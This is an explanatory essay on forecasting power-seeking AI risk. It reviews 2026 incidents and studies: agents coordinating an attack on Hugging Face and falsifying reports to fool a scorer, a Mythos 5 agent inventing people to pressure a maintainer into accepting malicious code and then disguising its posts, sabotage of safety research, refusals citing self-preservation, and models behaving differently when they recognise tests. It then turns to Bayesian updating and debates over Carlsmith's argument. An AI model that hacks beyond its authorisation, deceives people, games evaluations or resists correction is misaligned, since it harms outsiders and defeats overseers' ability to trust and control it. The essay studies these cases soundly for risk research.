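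Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their task, and one refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to his data, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. Far more often, agents noted the problem and continued. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

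These figures are hard to turn into a rate, partly because METR's report doesn't give the exact number of agents OpenAI launched. If it was 20,000, then 6% used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. Most of the others may never have met an impossible task or come across the messages. The 700 decisions to join were also far from independent, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model reading the same board. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some circumstances, so some may have taken messages from other agents as instructions.

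### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a smaller episode later in July. AISI, a government body that tests leading models, ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

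Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), Sol in one of 35 (about 3%), and the remaining five models in none of their 44 combined runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

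That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the change, but he refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as calling this its clearest example of an AI agent showing sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought several cases came close.

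The agents' goal was to solve the exercise, and they were under some pressure. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to test the models' full capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

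Another testing organisation reported further cases on the day AISI published its findings. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), models from the two companies had tried to compromise outsiders' systems and sometimes succeeded.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and presented it as better behaved than its predecessor. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software security company Socket, reports that in OpenAI's tests GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to attack 48% of the time, while Astra never did.

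AISI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. In a fully simulated setting with the cyber classifiers off, AISI measured how often each model completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were out of bounds. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

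Both sets of figures could be accurate. A more capable model may complete more attacks because it fails less often, even if it makes no more attempts. The tests may also have set different limits. An agent might never touch a forbidden machine when its instructions name the permitted one, but still trick a stranger into running its code when the instructions don't mention strangers. Neither 0% nor 29.2% is a general rate at which Astra oversteps its authority.

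### Access taken for a task and power kept from people

In these incidents, nearly everything the agents did outside the laboratory was an attempt to gain access for a task. Breaking into other people's computers counts as power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, so the pursuit reading now has real examples. Agents with an ordinary goal pursued credentials, servers and influence over people that nobody had given them, and they did so in large numbers when the intended route was blocked.

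Evidence that systems will keep power against human wishes is much thinner, and most of it comes from staged threats. In the British test, after somebody publicly challenged its code, the Mythos 5 agent changed its earlier posts to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. This is the closest example, because the agent looked for a way to continue after a person objected. At Hugging Face, many agents looked for ways around automatic security checks, which the company presumably wanted to keep them out. In at least 96 of the records, about 7%, agents falsified part of the account of their own actions, mostly in small experiments. They were trying to deceive the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of an effort to deceive people.

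Some of the agents' behaviour fits badly with a drive to survive. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs or ruin their scores, because the results might help the others. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then wrote "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." These agents had little left to gain for themselves, so by Omohundro's argument they had little reason to avoid being switched off.

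Attempts to stop the agents provide a little more evidence. METR quotes three agents that noticed when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Two decided to wait, one of them after considering whether it could obtain a new credential, and the third told the others that its credential no longer worked. Most of the attack's coordinators had stopped running by then, probably because something outside their control had ended them. OpenAI has reported that agents broke into more of its own systems over the following week, but METR did not investigate those break-ins. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert and found no agent that had tried to break out of its test systems.

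In early July, heavy traffic from agents caused an internal OpenAI system to fail. OpenAI paused some evaluations and wiped the messages that agents had been leaving on the system. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the next evening a new batch of agents had built new message boards. The new agents had no evident knowledge of what OpenAI had removed, so they weren't resisting its removal. But the episode shows how a disposition shared by every copy of a model can undo a correction without any agent defending what it had.

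All these agents also ran only briefly and had limited goals, so we would expect them not to hoard even if agents with longer-term goals would. And a system that recognised a test might behave differently in it, which affects how much weight to give any of these results.

The table gives the main results, which include a share of tasks, a share of runs and a count of agents. These figures are not comparable with each other.

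| Evidence | Goal and pressure | Setting and safeguards | Result | What the system was doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiments, 2025 | Given a goal, then faced with replacement or another obstacle | Staged scenarios | Models from every major provider tested sometimes chose to do harm | Keeping its position against human wishes |
| Shutdown experiments, as *Instrumental Choices* rates them | Under stress; results depend heavily on the prompt | Staged; low to medium realism | Confounded, so no reliable rate | Continuing to run |
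| *SysAdmin* | Given tasks, without explicit requests to seek power | Benchmark | 1.82% of tasks, lower after correction | Power-seeking of any kind, as a judge model saw it |
| Alparslan and colleagues | Given written scenarios | Answers only, no actions | 25.0%, then 46.1%, then 11.8% of 76 answers as training went on | Writing about instrumental behaviour |
| METR on Hugging Face | Given a hacking task, often an impossible one | Real computers; classifiers off for GPT-5.6 Sol | About 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents used the board; about 700 attacked | Gaining access to learn how a test worked |
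| AISI, July runs | Given a hard hacking task, sometimes with a faulty prompt | Real internet; classifiers off | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | Gaining access; one agent disguised its actions when challenged |
| AISI on GPT-6 Astra | Given a hacking task; nobody requested the attack | Full simulation; classifiers off | 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Gaining access |
| OpenAI's figures, as Socket reports them | Given an authorised target | OpenAI's own tests | 0% for Astra, 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Going beyond the authorised target |

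## Turning observed behaviour into a probability for the premise

In AISI's July test, agents acted against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. This is a rate per run, not the probability of the High-Impact Failures premise. Using it as that probability would also assume that all these acts were power-seeking, that 122 runs are enough to establish the rate, that companies will use such systems the way AISI tested them, and that more capable systems will behave similarly. A forecaster should check these assumptions and then use the evidence to adjust her existing probability for the premise.

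### Deciding whether an act counts

Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking, where designers did not intend the behaviour, include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, impersonating humans, coordinating illicitly with other AI systems, and resisting attempts to monitor or retrain a system. The attack on Hugging Face fits several of these examples. The breakouts from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* also count. One of AISI's agents impersonated people, though none broke out of a contained environment. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces AISI's diagram of the episode. The agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting a fake endorsement of its own code, so that the endorsement would look independent.

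The Mythos 5 agent described the maintainer it was deceiving as a simulated character in the exercise. That could have been an honest error, and mistakes do not count as misaligned behaviour.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI. They restarted the model from a summary of its work, at the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, and simulated everything it did afterwards. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it went on to attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked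 in 3 of 25 samples.

A simple mistake should disappear once the model has the facts, so these results are good evidence that the behaviour counts. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer might also have written that file. Some doubt remains because the follow-up was a simulation, and the model may sometimes have recognised it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised simulations too often.

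Automatic judges can also miscount. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reported that some AI research assistants had sabotaged safety research, but people who checked a sample of the reports found that every report in the sample was wrong. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research that would make models less autonomous, sometimes on the grounds that self-preservation was worth keeping. These refusals are harder to classify, because resisting retraining is on Carlsmith's list but an open refusal leaves people free to do the work another way. A forecaster can count them or leave them out, as long as she applies the same rule to every study.

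The table sorts the main cases by the strongest reading of the power-seeking claim that each one supports.

| Behaviour | Strongest reading it supports | What the system was trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers that favour gaining power | Usefulness | Answer a question |
| Open refusals to help with safety research | Pursuit, if refusals count at all | Avoid a task it objected to |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Pursuit | Pass a test |
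| Attack on the maintainer in AISI's test | Pursuit | Solve an exercise |
| Blackmail in Anthropic's staged experiments | Pursuit, in an invented situation | Avoid replacement |

None of these supports the catastrophic-pursuit reading. The staged experiments come closest, because some models in the extreme scenarios took actions that risked a person's death, but they did so to keep a job, not to control humanity.

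### Putting an interval on the rate

A 95% interval for a rate contains every rate under which the observed result would be unsurprising, meaning that the observed number of events is within about two standard deviations of the expected number. If the true rate is r, the expected number in n independent runs is n × r. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number usually strays from that, is the square root of n × r × (1 − r).

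Observing 10 events in 122 runs, a rate of about 8%, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4.5% to 14.4%. A true rate of 4.5% would produce 5.5 events on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and a true rate of 14.4% would produce 17.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The observed 10 is about two standard deviations from each average.

Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent, and some agents used what earlier agents had left behind. If the 122 runs held only as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval would be 3% to 21%. The 8% is also an average over seven very different models, so it doesn't describe any one of them. The interval for Mythos 5, with nine events in 43 runs, is about 11% to 35%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with one event in 35 runs, it is about 0.5% to 14.5%.

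The remaining five models had no events in 44 runs between them, but a rate of zero is only the lowest possibility. To find the highest, ask what rate would give a 5% chance of seeing nothing:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 44 runs the limit is about 7%. But each of the five models had only about nine runs, for which the limit is about 28%. (This figure comes from the exact formula because the approximation is poor for so few runs.) Nine runs without the behaviour are too few to show that a model is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

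A larger example comes from AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. In 297 scenarios, AISI found no case in which any of four Claude models began to sabotage the research of its own accord. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the rate for a given model could still be as high as 1%. A rate that high would matter a great deal to a company that gave its models thousands of research tasks a week.

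A test in which the model never seeks power can yield more information if the researchers measure how close it came to doing so. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was power-seeking. They recorded both its choice and the probability that it would choose the power-seeking answer. A developer can then see that one job description raises the probability to 40% and another to only 1%, even if the model avoids that answer in both cases. Jones and colleagues caution that multiple-choice answers might not reflect how a model behaves when it is free to act.

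The forecaster must also choose which runs to count. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI later searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour. But AISI restricts network access in its other tests, so most of those agents probably had no way to reach an outsider. If the search found nothing more, a rate of 10 in 40,000 would therefore probably understate how often agents behave this way when they can.

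### Models that recognise a test

The open internet access, missing classifiers and faulty prompts in the July test probably all pushed the rate above what ordinary use would produce. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can push the rate either way, so its effect is harder to judge.

Models can often distinguish tests from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) lists some of the clues, such as wording typical of tests, a tool for submitting answers, and unusually formal conversation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The classifiers scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

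Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned before acting. The preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%, or 17.1% with reasoning. These mentions don't show a firm belief, since the models often went on to treat the situation as real.

They also distinguish two sources of suspicion. A model may find the simulated surroundings unconvincing, for instance because a tool returns odd results, or it may find the task itself suspicious, because few people ask an assistant to retrain its own successor. Suspicion of the surroundings would disappear in real use, so it makes the test less informative. Suspicion of the task might remain, because a real request that sensitive would look just as suspicious.

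Models often behave better when they suspect a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 36% of runs, then observing power-seeking in 2% of all runs implies a rate of about 3% (2% ÷ 0.64) in the other 64%, which is a small correction. If the model suspected a test in 90% of runs, however, the same observation would imply a rate of 20% in the remaining 10%.

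But nobody knows the true share. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a useful check in which a developer compares how often its model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. Similar rates suggest that the tests are realistic, but the developer acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites work showing that the effect of awareness on behaviour varies in size and direction between models.

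Behaviour may vary partly because models suspect different things. A model that thinks someone is checking its honesty has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise with imaginary victims has a reason to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 justified its attack on the grounds that its target wasn't real. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked, but they think this may be partly because it more often reasoned that its alignment might be under test. Its clean record might therefore reflect better values, better detection of tests, or both.

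### Contrived tests are neither forecasts nor worthless

Some of the highest rates in the research are like crash-test results, which show what happens to passengers in a crash but not how often drivers crash. Mythos 5 attacked in every sample with 16 additions, but only because Järviniemi and colleagues had restarted it when it was already about to attack. Their result therefore doesn't measure how often the model gets to that point, only how reliably it stops once there.

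AISI ran a similar experiment on safety research, giving models a record of work in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning and its public account of its work disagreed in 65% of cases, against 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Turning the 7% into a forecast would require knowing how often a model inherits sabotaged work. If that happened in one task in a hundred, Mythos Preview would continue the sabotage in about seven tasks in 10,000.

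The opposite error is to dismiss every result because the test was artificial. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. He may be right, but people outside laboratories also give agents internet access and difficult tasks. AISI warns in particular about agents that companies use for internal research, where conditions can be nearly as permissive as in a test.

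Bad behaviour can't be dismissed just because the model thought nobody was real. In July the model thought so and was wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models claim to be in a simulation even during real use, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence despite such claims. Their advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence is.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

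Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves its probability unchanged.

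Suppose the claim is that highly capable systems will often take access or resources without permission in ordinary work, which is a form of the pursuit reading. The lack of real-world examples in 2023 was only slightly reassuring because, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* points out, models at the time may not have been goal-directed enough to seek power even if later ones would. Suppose a forecaster settled on a starting probability of 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

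She then considers Anthropic's blackmail experiments. She thinks results like these would be 90% likely if the claim were true and still 60% likely if it were false, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The ratio is 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5, which moves her odds to 1.5 to 3, or a probability of 33%.

The incidents of summer 2026 are stronger evidence, since they happened on real computers and nobody had planned them. Suppose she gives them an 80% probability if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, a ratio of 4. On their own, they would raise her probability for the claim from 25% to 57%. Together with the experiments, they would raise it to 67%, or odds of 6 to 3.

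Most mistakes in choosing a ratio come from the second probability, because people easily see that an incident fits a claim but forget to ask how likely it would have been if the claim were false. Someone who shares Willison's view might put the incidents at 90% if the claim is true and 80% if it is false, because any capable agent would probably behave that way under those conditions. Her ratio would be about 1.1, and she would move only from 25% to 27%. She and the first forecaster agree about what happened but disagree about how a system with no general tendency to seek power would have behaved in the same test. Researchers could investigate that by rerunning the test with the classifiers on and the prompts corrected.

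Doubts about the quality of a result bring the ratio closer to 1. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the faulty prompts and missing safeguards would have made any model misbehave. The first forecaster should expect the incidents with probability 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 = 84% if the claim is true, and 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 = 36% if it is false. The ratio falls from 4 to about 2.3, and the incidents alone raise her probability for the claim to 44% instead of 57%.

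The same calculation applies to reassuring evidence. If finding no sabotage in AISI's 297 scenarios was 50% likely if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.56, and her probability falls from 67% to 53%. But AISI also found that all the models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when prompted to. If she thinks a power-seeking model would have recognised the test and behaved well, finding no sabotage might be 85% likely even if the claim is true. Her probability would then fall only to about 65%.

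### Several results from one laboratory

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others once we know whether the claim is true. Suppose a laboratory publishes ten experiments, each with a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying them gives about 58, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 25% to 95% even though each result is weak evidence.

The ratio for a second result should take the first one into account. If the same researchers use similar scenarios, the same judge model and many of the same AI systems, a second positive result is nearly certain once they have the first. It might be 95% likely if the claim is true and 90% likely if it is false, a ratio of about 1.06. The two results together then have a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2.25, and move her to 35% instead of 43%.

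Two AISI studies, by Souly and colleagues and by Järviniemi and colleagues, simulated their scenarios with versions of the same tool, Petri, which uses one AI model to generate another's surroundings. If Petri makes scenarios slightly unconvincing in some consistent way, that will affect both studies. Järviniemi and colleagues also re-examined the July incident, so their study can help explain that incident but doesn't add another one. News reports of the same 19 actions don't add to the count either.

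A modest result from a different laboratory, using a different test on a different company's models, could shift a careful forecaster's probability more than a fifth alarming result from the first laboratory, because the evidence is more independent.

### More capable systems and larger attempts

The forecaster's claim is about future systems, so she also has to decide how much of today's behaviour will carry over. With up to 16 pieces of information added to the summary, Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would do real harm. That suggests a general weakness in current training methods rather than a quirk of Mythos 5, which gives some reason to expect the behaviour to carry over. But the finding depended partly on the wording of the question. When the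 researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* describes experiments in which more capable agents with badly specified goals strayed further from what their designers wanted, sometimes suddenly. This is a reason to distrust smooth extrapolation in either direction, and a forecaster might reasonably move all her likelihood ratios closer to 1 for systems far more capable than those tested. Carlsmith remarks that power-seeking is most dangerous when a system uses its strongest abilities for it. A great hacker who sought influence through bad journalism, for example, would pose little threat. The agents of 2026 were seeking access by hacking, which is one of their strongest abilities.

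Showing that AI systems would attempt something larger requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose she starts with 25% for the pursuit reading and 10% for the catastrophic-pursuit reading, which can be true only if the pursuit reading is. The stronger reading then has a 40% chance of being true if the pursuit reading is true. The incidents of 2026, with a likelihood ratio of 4, raise the pursuit reading to 57%. If systems that would take over the world and systems that would only steal credentials are equally likely to behave as these agents did, the 40% stays the same, and her probability for the stronger reading rises to 0.4 × 57%, or about 23%.

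She would be wrong to leave it at 10% on the grounds that no agent tried to take over the world, and equally wrong to raise the 40%. Only evidence that distinguishes the two kinds of system should change that figure. It should rise if a system repeatedly fought to recover access that people had removed, and fall if systems promptly gave up access even when they had long-term goals and a good chance of keeping it. The agents of 2026 ran too briefly to give her much reason to change the 40%.

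## Multiplying the premises without distorting the result

A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of the premises correctly and still get a misleading answer. Carlsmith names three ways this can happen in a long argument. The forecaster may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when judging a later one. She may dislike giving any premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the product. And the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false.

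### Why long chains tend to come out low

Failing to imagine that the earlier premises are true distorts the result most when several premises depend on the same thing. The reader discussed earlier began by thinking a strong and a weak tendency to seek power equally likely. If she left those odds unchanged as she accepted each premise, she would give High-Impact Failures 50% instead of 65%, and Disempowerment about 24% instead of 40%. Her overall estimate would fall from about 5% to 2.3%.

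Reluctance to give high probabilities can distort the result as much. Suppose an argument has six premises that each deserve 97%. Their product is 83%. Someone who never goes above 85% is twelve points too low on each premise, but her product is 38%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this group of errors the multiple stage fallacy. The *Multiple stage fallacy* page on Arbital, an online reference work, illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Silver's initial 2% may have been reasonable. His likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had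 already passed four stages would still have at best a 50% chance at each remaining one. People find this mistake hard to avoid even when they know that each probability should assume the earlier stages were passed, because imagining a surprising event changes their expectations less than seeing it happen.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. He criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied together the probabilities of the steps needed for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) to work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, that he could see only one realistic route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to come out high. He admitted that an early version had so many categories of miscellaneous failure that "other reasons" came to 75%. But he thinks breaking a question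 into steps usually helps, and points out that businesses routinely do this to estimate what share of potential customers will buy. However, a business can check its estimate against next month's sales, which isn't possible for an estimate of Disempowerment.

Carlsmith answers that short arguments have the opposite fault, since they can hide how many conditions the conclusion depends on. An AI takeover still requires capable systems, flawed objectives, careless deployment and failed correction, even when someone gives it a single probability without assessing each of these. He adds that a bias in one method does not show that another is better, and that some outcomes really do require many things to happen.

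### A panel whose numbers did not multiply to its total

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) to review Carlsmith's report. The table below shows their combined figures from May 2023 next to those of nine earlier reviewers who gave a probability for every premise. The last two rows compare the product of each column with the forecasters' own overall estimates.

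| | Superforecasters | Nine reviewers, median | Nine reviewers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% | 62% |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 67% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 58% | 65% | 52% |
| High-Impact Failures | 25% | 63% | 58% |
| Disempowerment | 5% | 50% | 53% |
| Catastrophe | 40% | 90% | 84% |
| Product of the column | 0.2% | 10% | 6% |
| Overall estimate | 1% | 3.5% | 14% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were twice as likely to all hold as Carlsmith did, and the last three about one-fiftieth as likely. So they accepted that companies would struggle to build capable systems that don't seek power, but doubted that the power-seeking would do enormous damage, that it would go as far as disempowering humanity, and that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. In the terms used here, they disagreed with him much more about degree than about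 prevalence, though a low figure for Disempowerment could also reflect confidence in human resistance.

The forecasters' overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the individual premises. The way Good Judgment combined the answers could explain this gap even if no forecaster made a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. One gives 10% and 60%, another 60% and 10%, and the last 10% and 10%. Multiplying each forecaster's two figures gives totals of 6%, 6% and 1%, with a median of 6%. But the median for each premise is 10%, and the product of those medians is only 1%.

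The nine reviewers' estimates show that multiplying medians can also give too high a total. Several reviewers were sceptical, but of different premises. One anonymous reviewer gave 10% to High-Impact Failures and at least 50% to every other premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner's lowest figures were 25% for Timelines and 20% for Disempowerment, while Ben Garfinkel's lowest was 15% for Alignment Difficulty. These low figures greatly reduced each reviewer's own total but had little effect on the median for each premise, so the product of the medians was about three times the median total.

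Averages erred the other way, because reviewers worried about one premise tended to worry about the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo gave every premise at least 75%, and his overall figure was 65%. Without him, the average falls from 14% to 7%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates warns that averages mislead when conditional probabilities range over several orders of magnitude, and these reviewers' totals ran from Kokotajlo's 65% to Thorstad's 0.00002%.

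The biases could also have produced the superforecasters' gap. Their 1% may include catastrophes that could happen even if a premise were false, in which case about four-fifths of the risk they saw came from scenarios the argument doesn't cover. Or they may have set Disempowerment too low because they didn't vividly imagine a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. For the product to reach 1% with the other five figures unchanged, Disempowerment would have to be 24% instead of 5%. They were asked about the multiple stage fallacy in the survey, so they had at least heard of the problem.

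The panel's answers to other questions also implied a risk higher than 0.2%. It gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from such a system getting out of control. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, though over a much longer period.

Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the panel's. Its written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to defer to superforecasters on such long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had already taken into account that many thoughtful people think the risk is lower than he does.

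### Reviewers who thought survival was the long chain

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, used the shorter, three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. He gave 85% to the claim that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, 95% to the claim that aligned ones will be much harder to build, and 95% to the claim that misaligned ones will then cause an existential catastrophe. He thought the product, 77%, was a little low, partly because he suspected he was committing the multiple stage fallacy and partly because he saw routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover.

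*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an online reference entry, defines its terms by contrasting Carlsmith with Soares. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring six conditions, while Soares thinks any of several conditions could cause it. In Soares's view, survival requires many things to go right. People would have to use AI to do something delicate, such as preventing anyone else from ever deploying a system that could kill everybody, while leaving the future in good hands. An AI system indifferent to people would have a far wider choice of cruder methods, and Soares imagines one that designs microscopic machines and hires people over the internet to make the first parts. He also expected governments and companies to respond badly, so people could fail at alignment even if it were not very hard.

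Soares's high numbers depend heavily on the first dangerous system being able to take over easily. In his replies, Carlsmith wondered whether the story would still hold without such machines, engineered diseases and unlimited hacking, and pointed out that technologies usually improve gradually, as aeroplanes did after 1903. If Soares is right about easy takeover, a weak form of instrumental convergence is enough. If he is wrong, his 95% for the last premise has to rest on claims about motives that he does not defend at length. The number of premises explains little of the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's total, since Carlsmith's own answers to the same three premises come to about 5%.

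Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave the six premises 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. He thought Carlsmith should have asked how people might reach a state in which disaster is extremely unlikely, rather than how they might avoid a disaster. He compared this to a board game, where good players aim for a position from which they will probably win. Readers who go through Carlsmith's premises tend to ask whether a particular system would disempower humanity, but they should also ask how likely it is that no developer will ever deploy one that would. If a state of such low risk is hard to reach, very high probabilities for the premises may be justified, even if they feel overconfident.

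Carlsmith replied that a full account of winning would bring in too much else, such as people misusing well-behaved systems, disappointing futures without a catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that the state Lifland described was important and that the report could have emphasized it more. Lifland's point is strongest when many developers can build dangerous systems, because they all have to be careful.

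### Assigning probabilities to ways of surviving

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts with the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then asks instead how humanity might survive, and finds four main ways. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, people reliably detect and disable any that would destroy humanity.

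They picture these as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes line up. The probability of catastrophe is then the probability that every slice fails. They estimate each slice's chance of failing on the assumption that the ones before it have already failed, and explain why with the example of a castaway whom two companies might each send a boat to rescue. To work out his chance of rescue, he needs to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not.

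Cappelen and colleagues think this puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, since they must say how humanity survives. Each story faces a difficulty. Large amounts of money and talent are pushing AI forward. A ban would need agreement among rivals who each gain by continuing. AI systems may compete with people for scarce resources and resist human plans to control them. Oversight would have to become more reliable as systems become more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues therefore argue that an optimist needs unreasonable confidence in the stories to rule out any significant risk.

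Rory Svarc replied in the same journal, *Philosophy of AI*. His *Defending Alignment* concentrates on the alignment story and objects that conflict does not entail destruction. States pursue long-term goals that favour some people over others, and often fight, but nobody would infer from this alone that they will destroy humanity. He makes the same complaint about instrumental convergence. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Like Thorstad, Svarc concludes that the argument needs a much stronger claim, close to the catastrophic-pursuit reading.

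Cappelen and colleagues answered that they had never claimed alignment would almost certainly fail. They also doubted the comparison with states, because states that deter each other are roughly matched in power, and people might have no way to deter a vastly more powerful system. They made concessions on instrumental convergence, and now break its contribution into three questions: whether an AI system will seek power and survival, whether people will treat it very badly, for instance by constantly destroying and replacing it, and whether catastrophe would follow if both were true. It is enough for their argument if the answers lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points.

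Instrumental convergence plays a much smaller role here than in Carlsmith's argument. Suppose the answers are 50%, 30% and 30%. Their product is 4.5%, so an optimist who had given alignment a 60% chance would lower it to 55.5%. The chance that this slice fails rises from 40% to 44.5%, and the total risk rises by about a ninth. A modest tendency to seek power is enough to produce that increase, but most of the case against alignment then has to come from elsewhere, such as the record of existing training methods.

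Svarc also remarks that anyone could negate each survival story and call the results "doom stories". The burden of proof therefore does not really move, because both lists concern the same four uncertain claims. The relabelling only changes which of them a reader feels obliged to defend.

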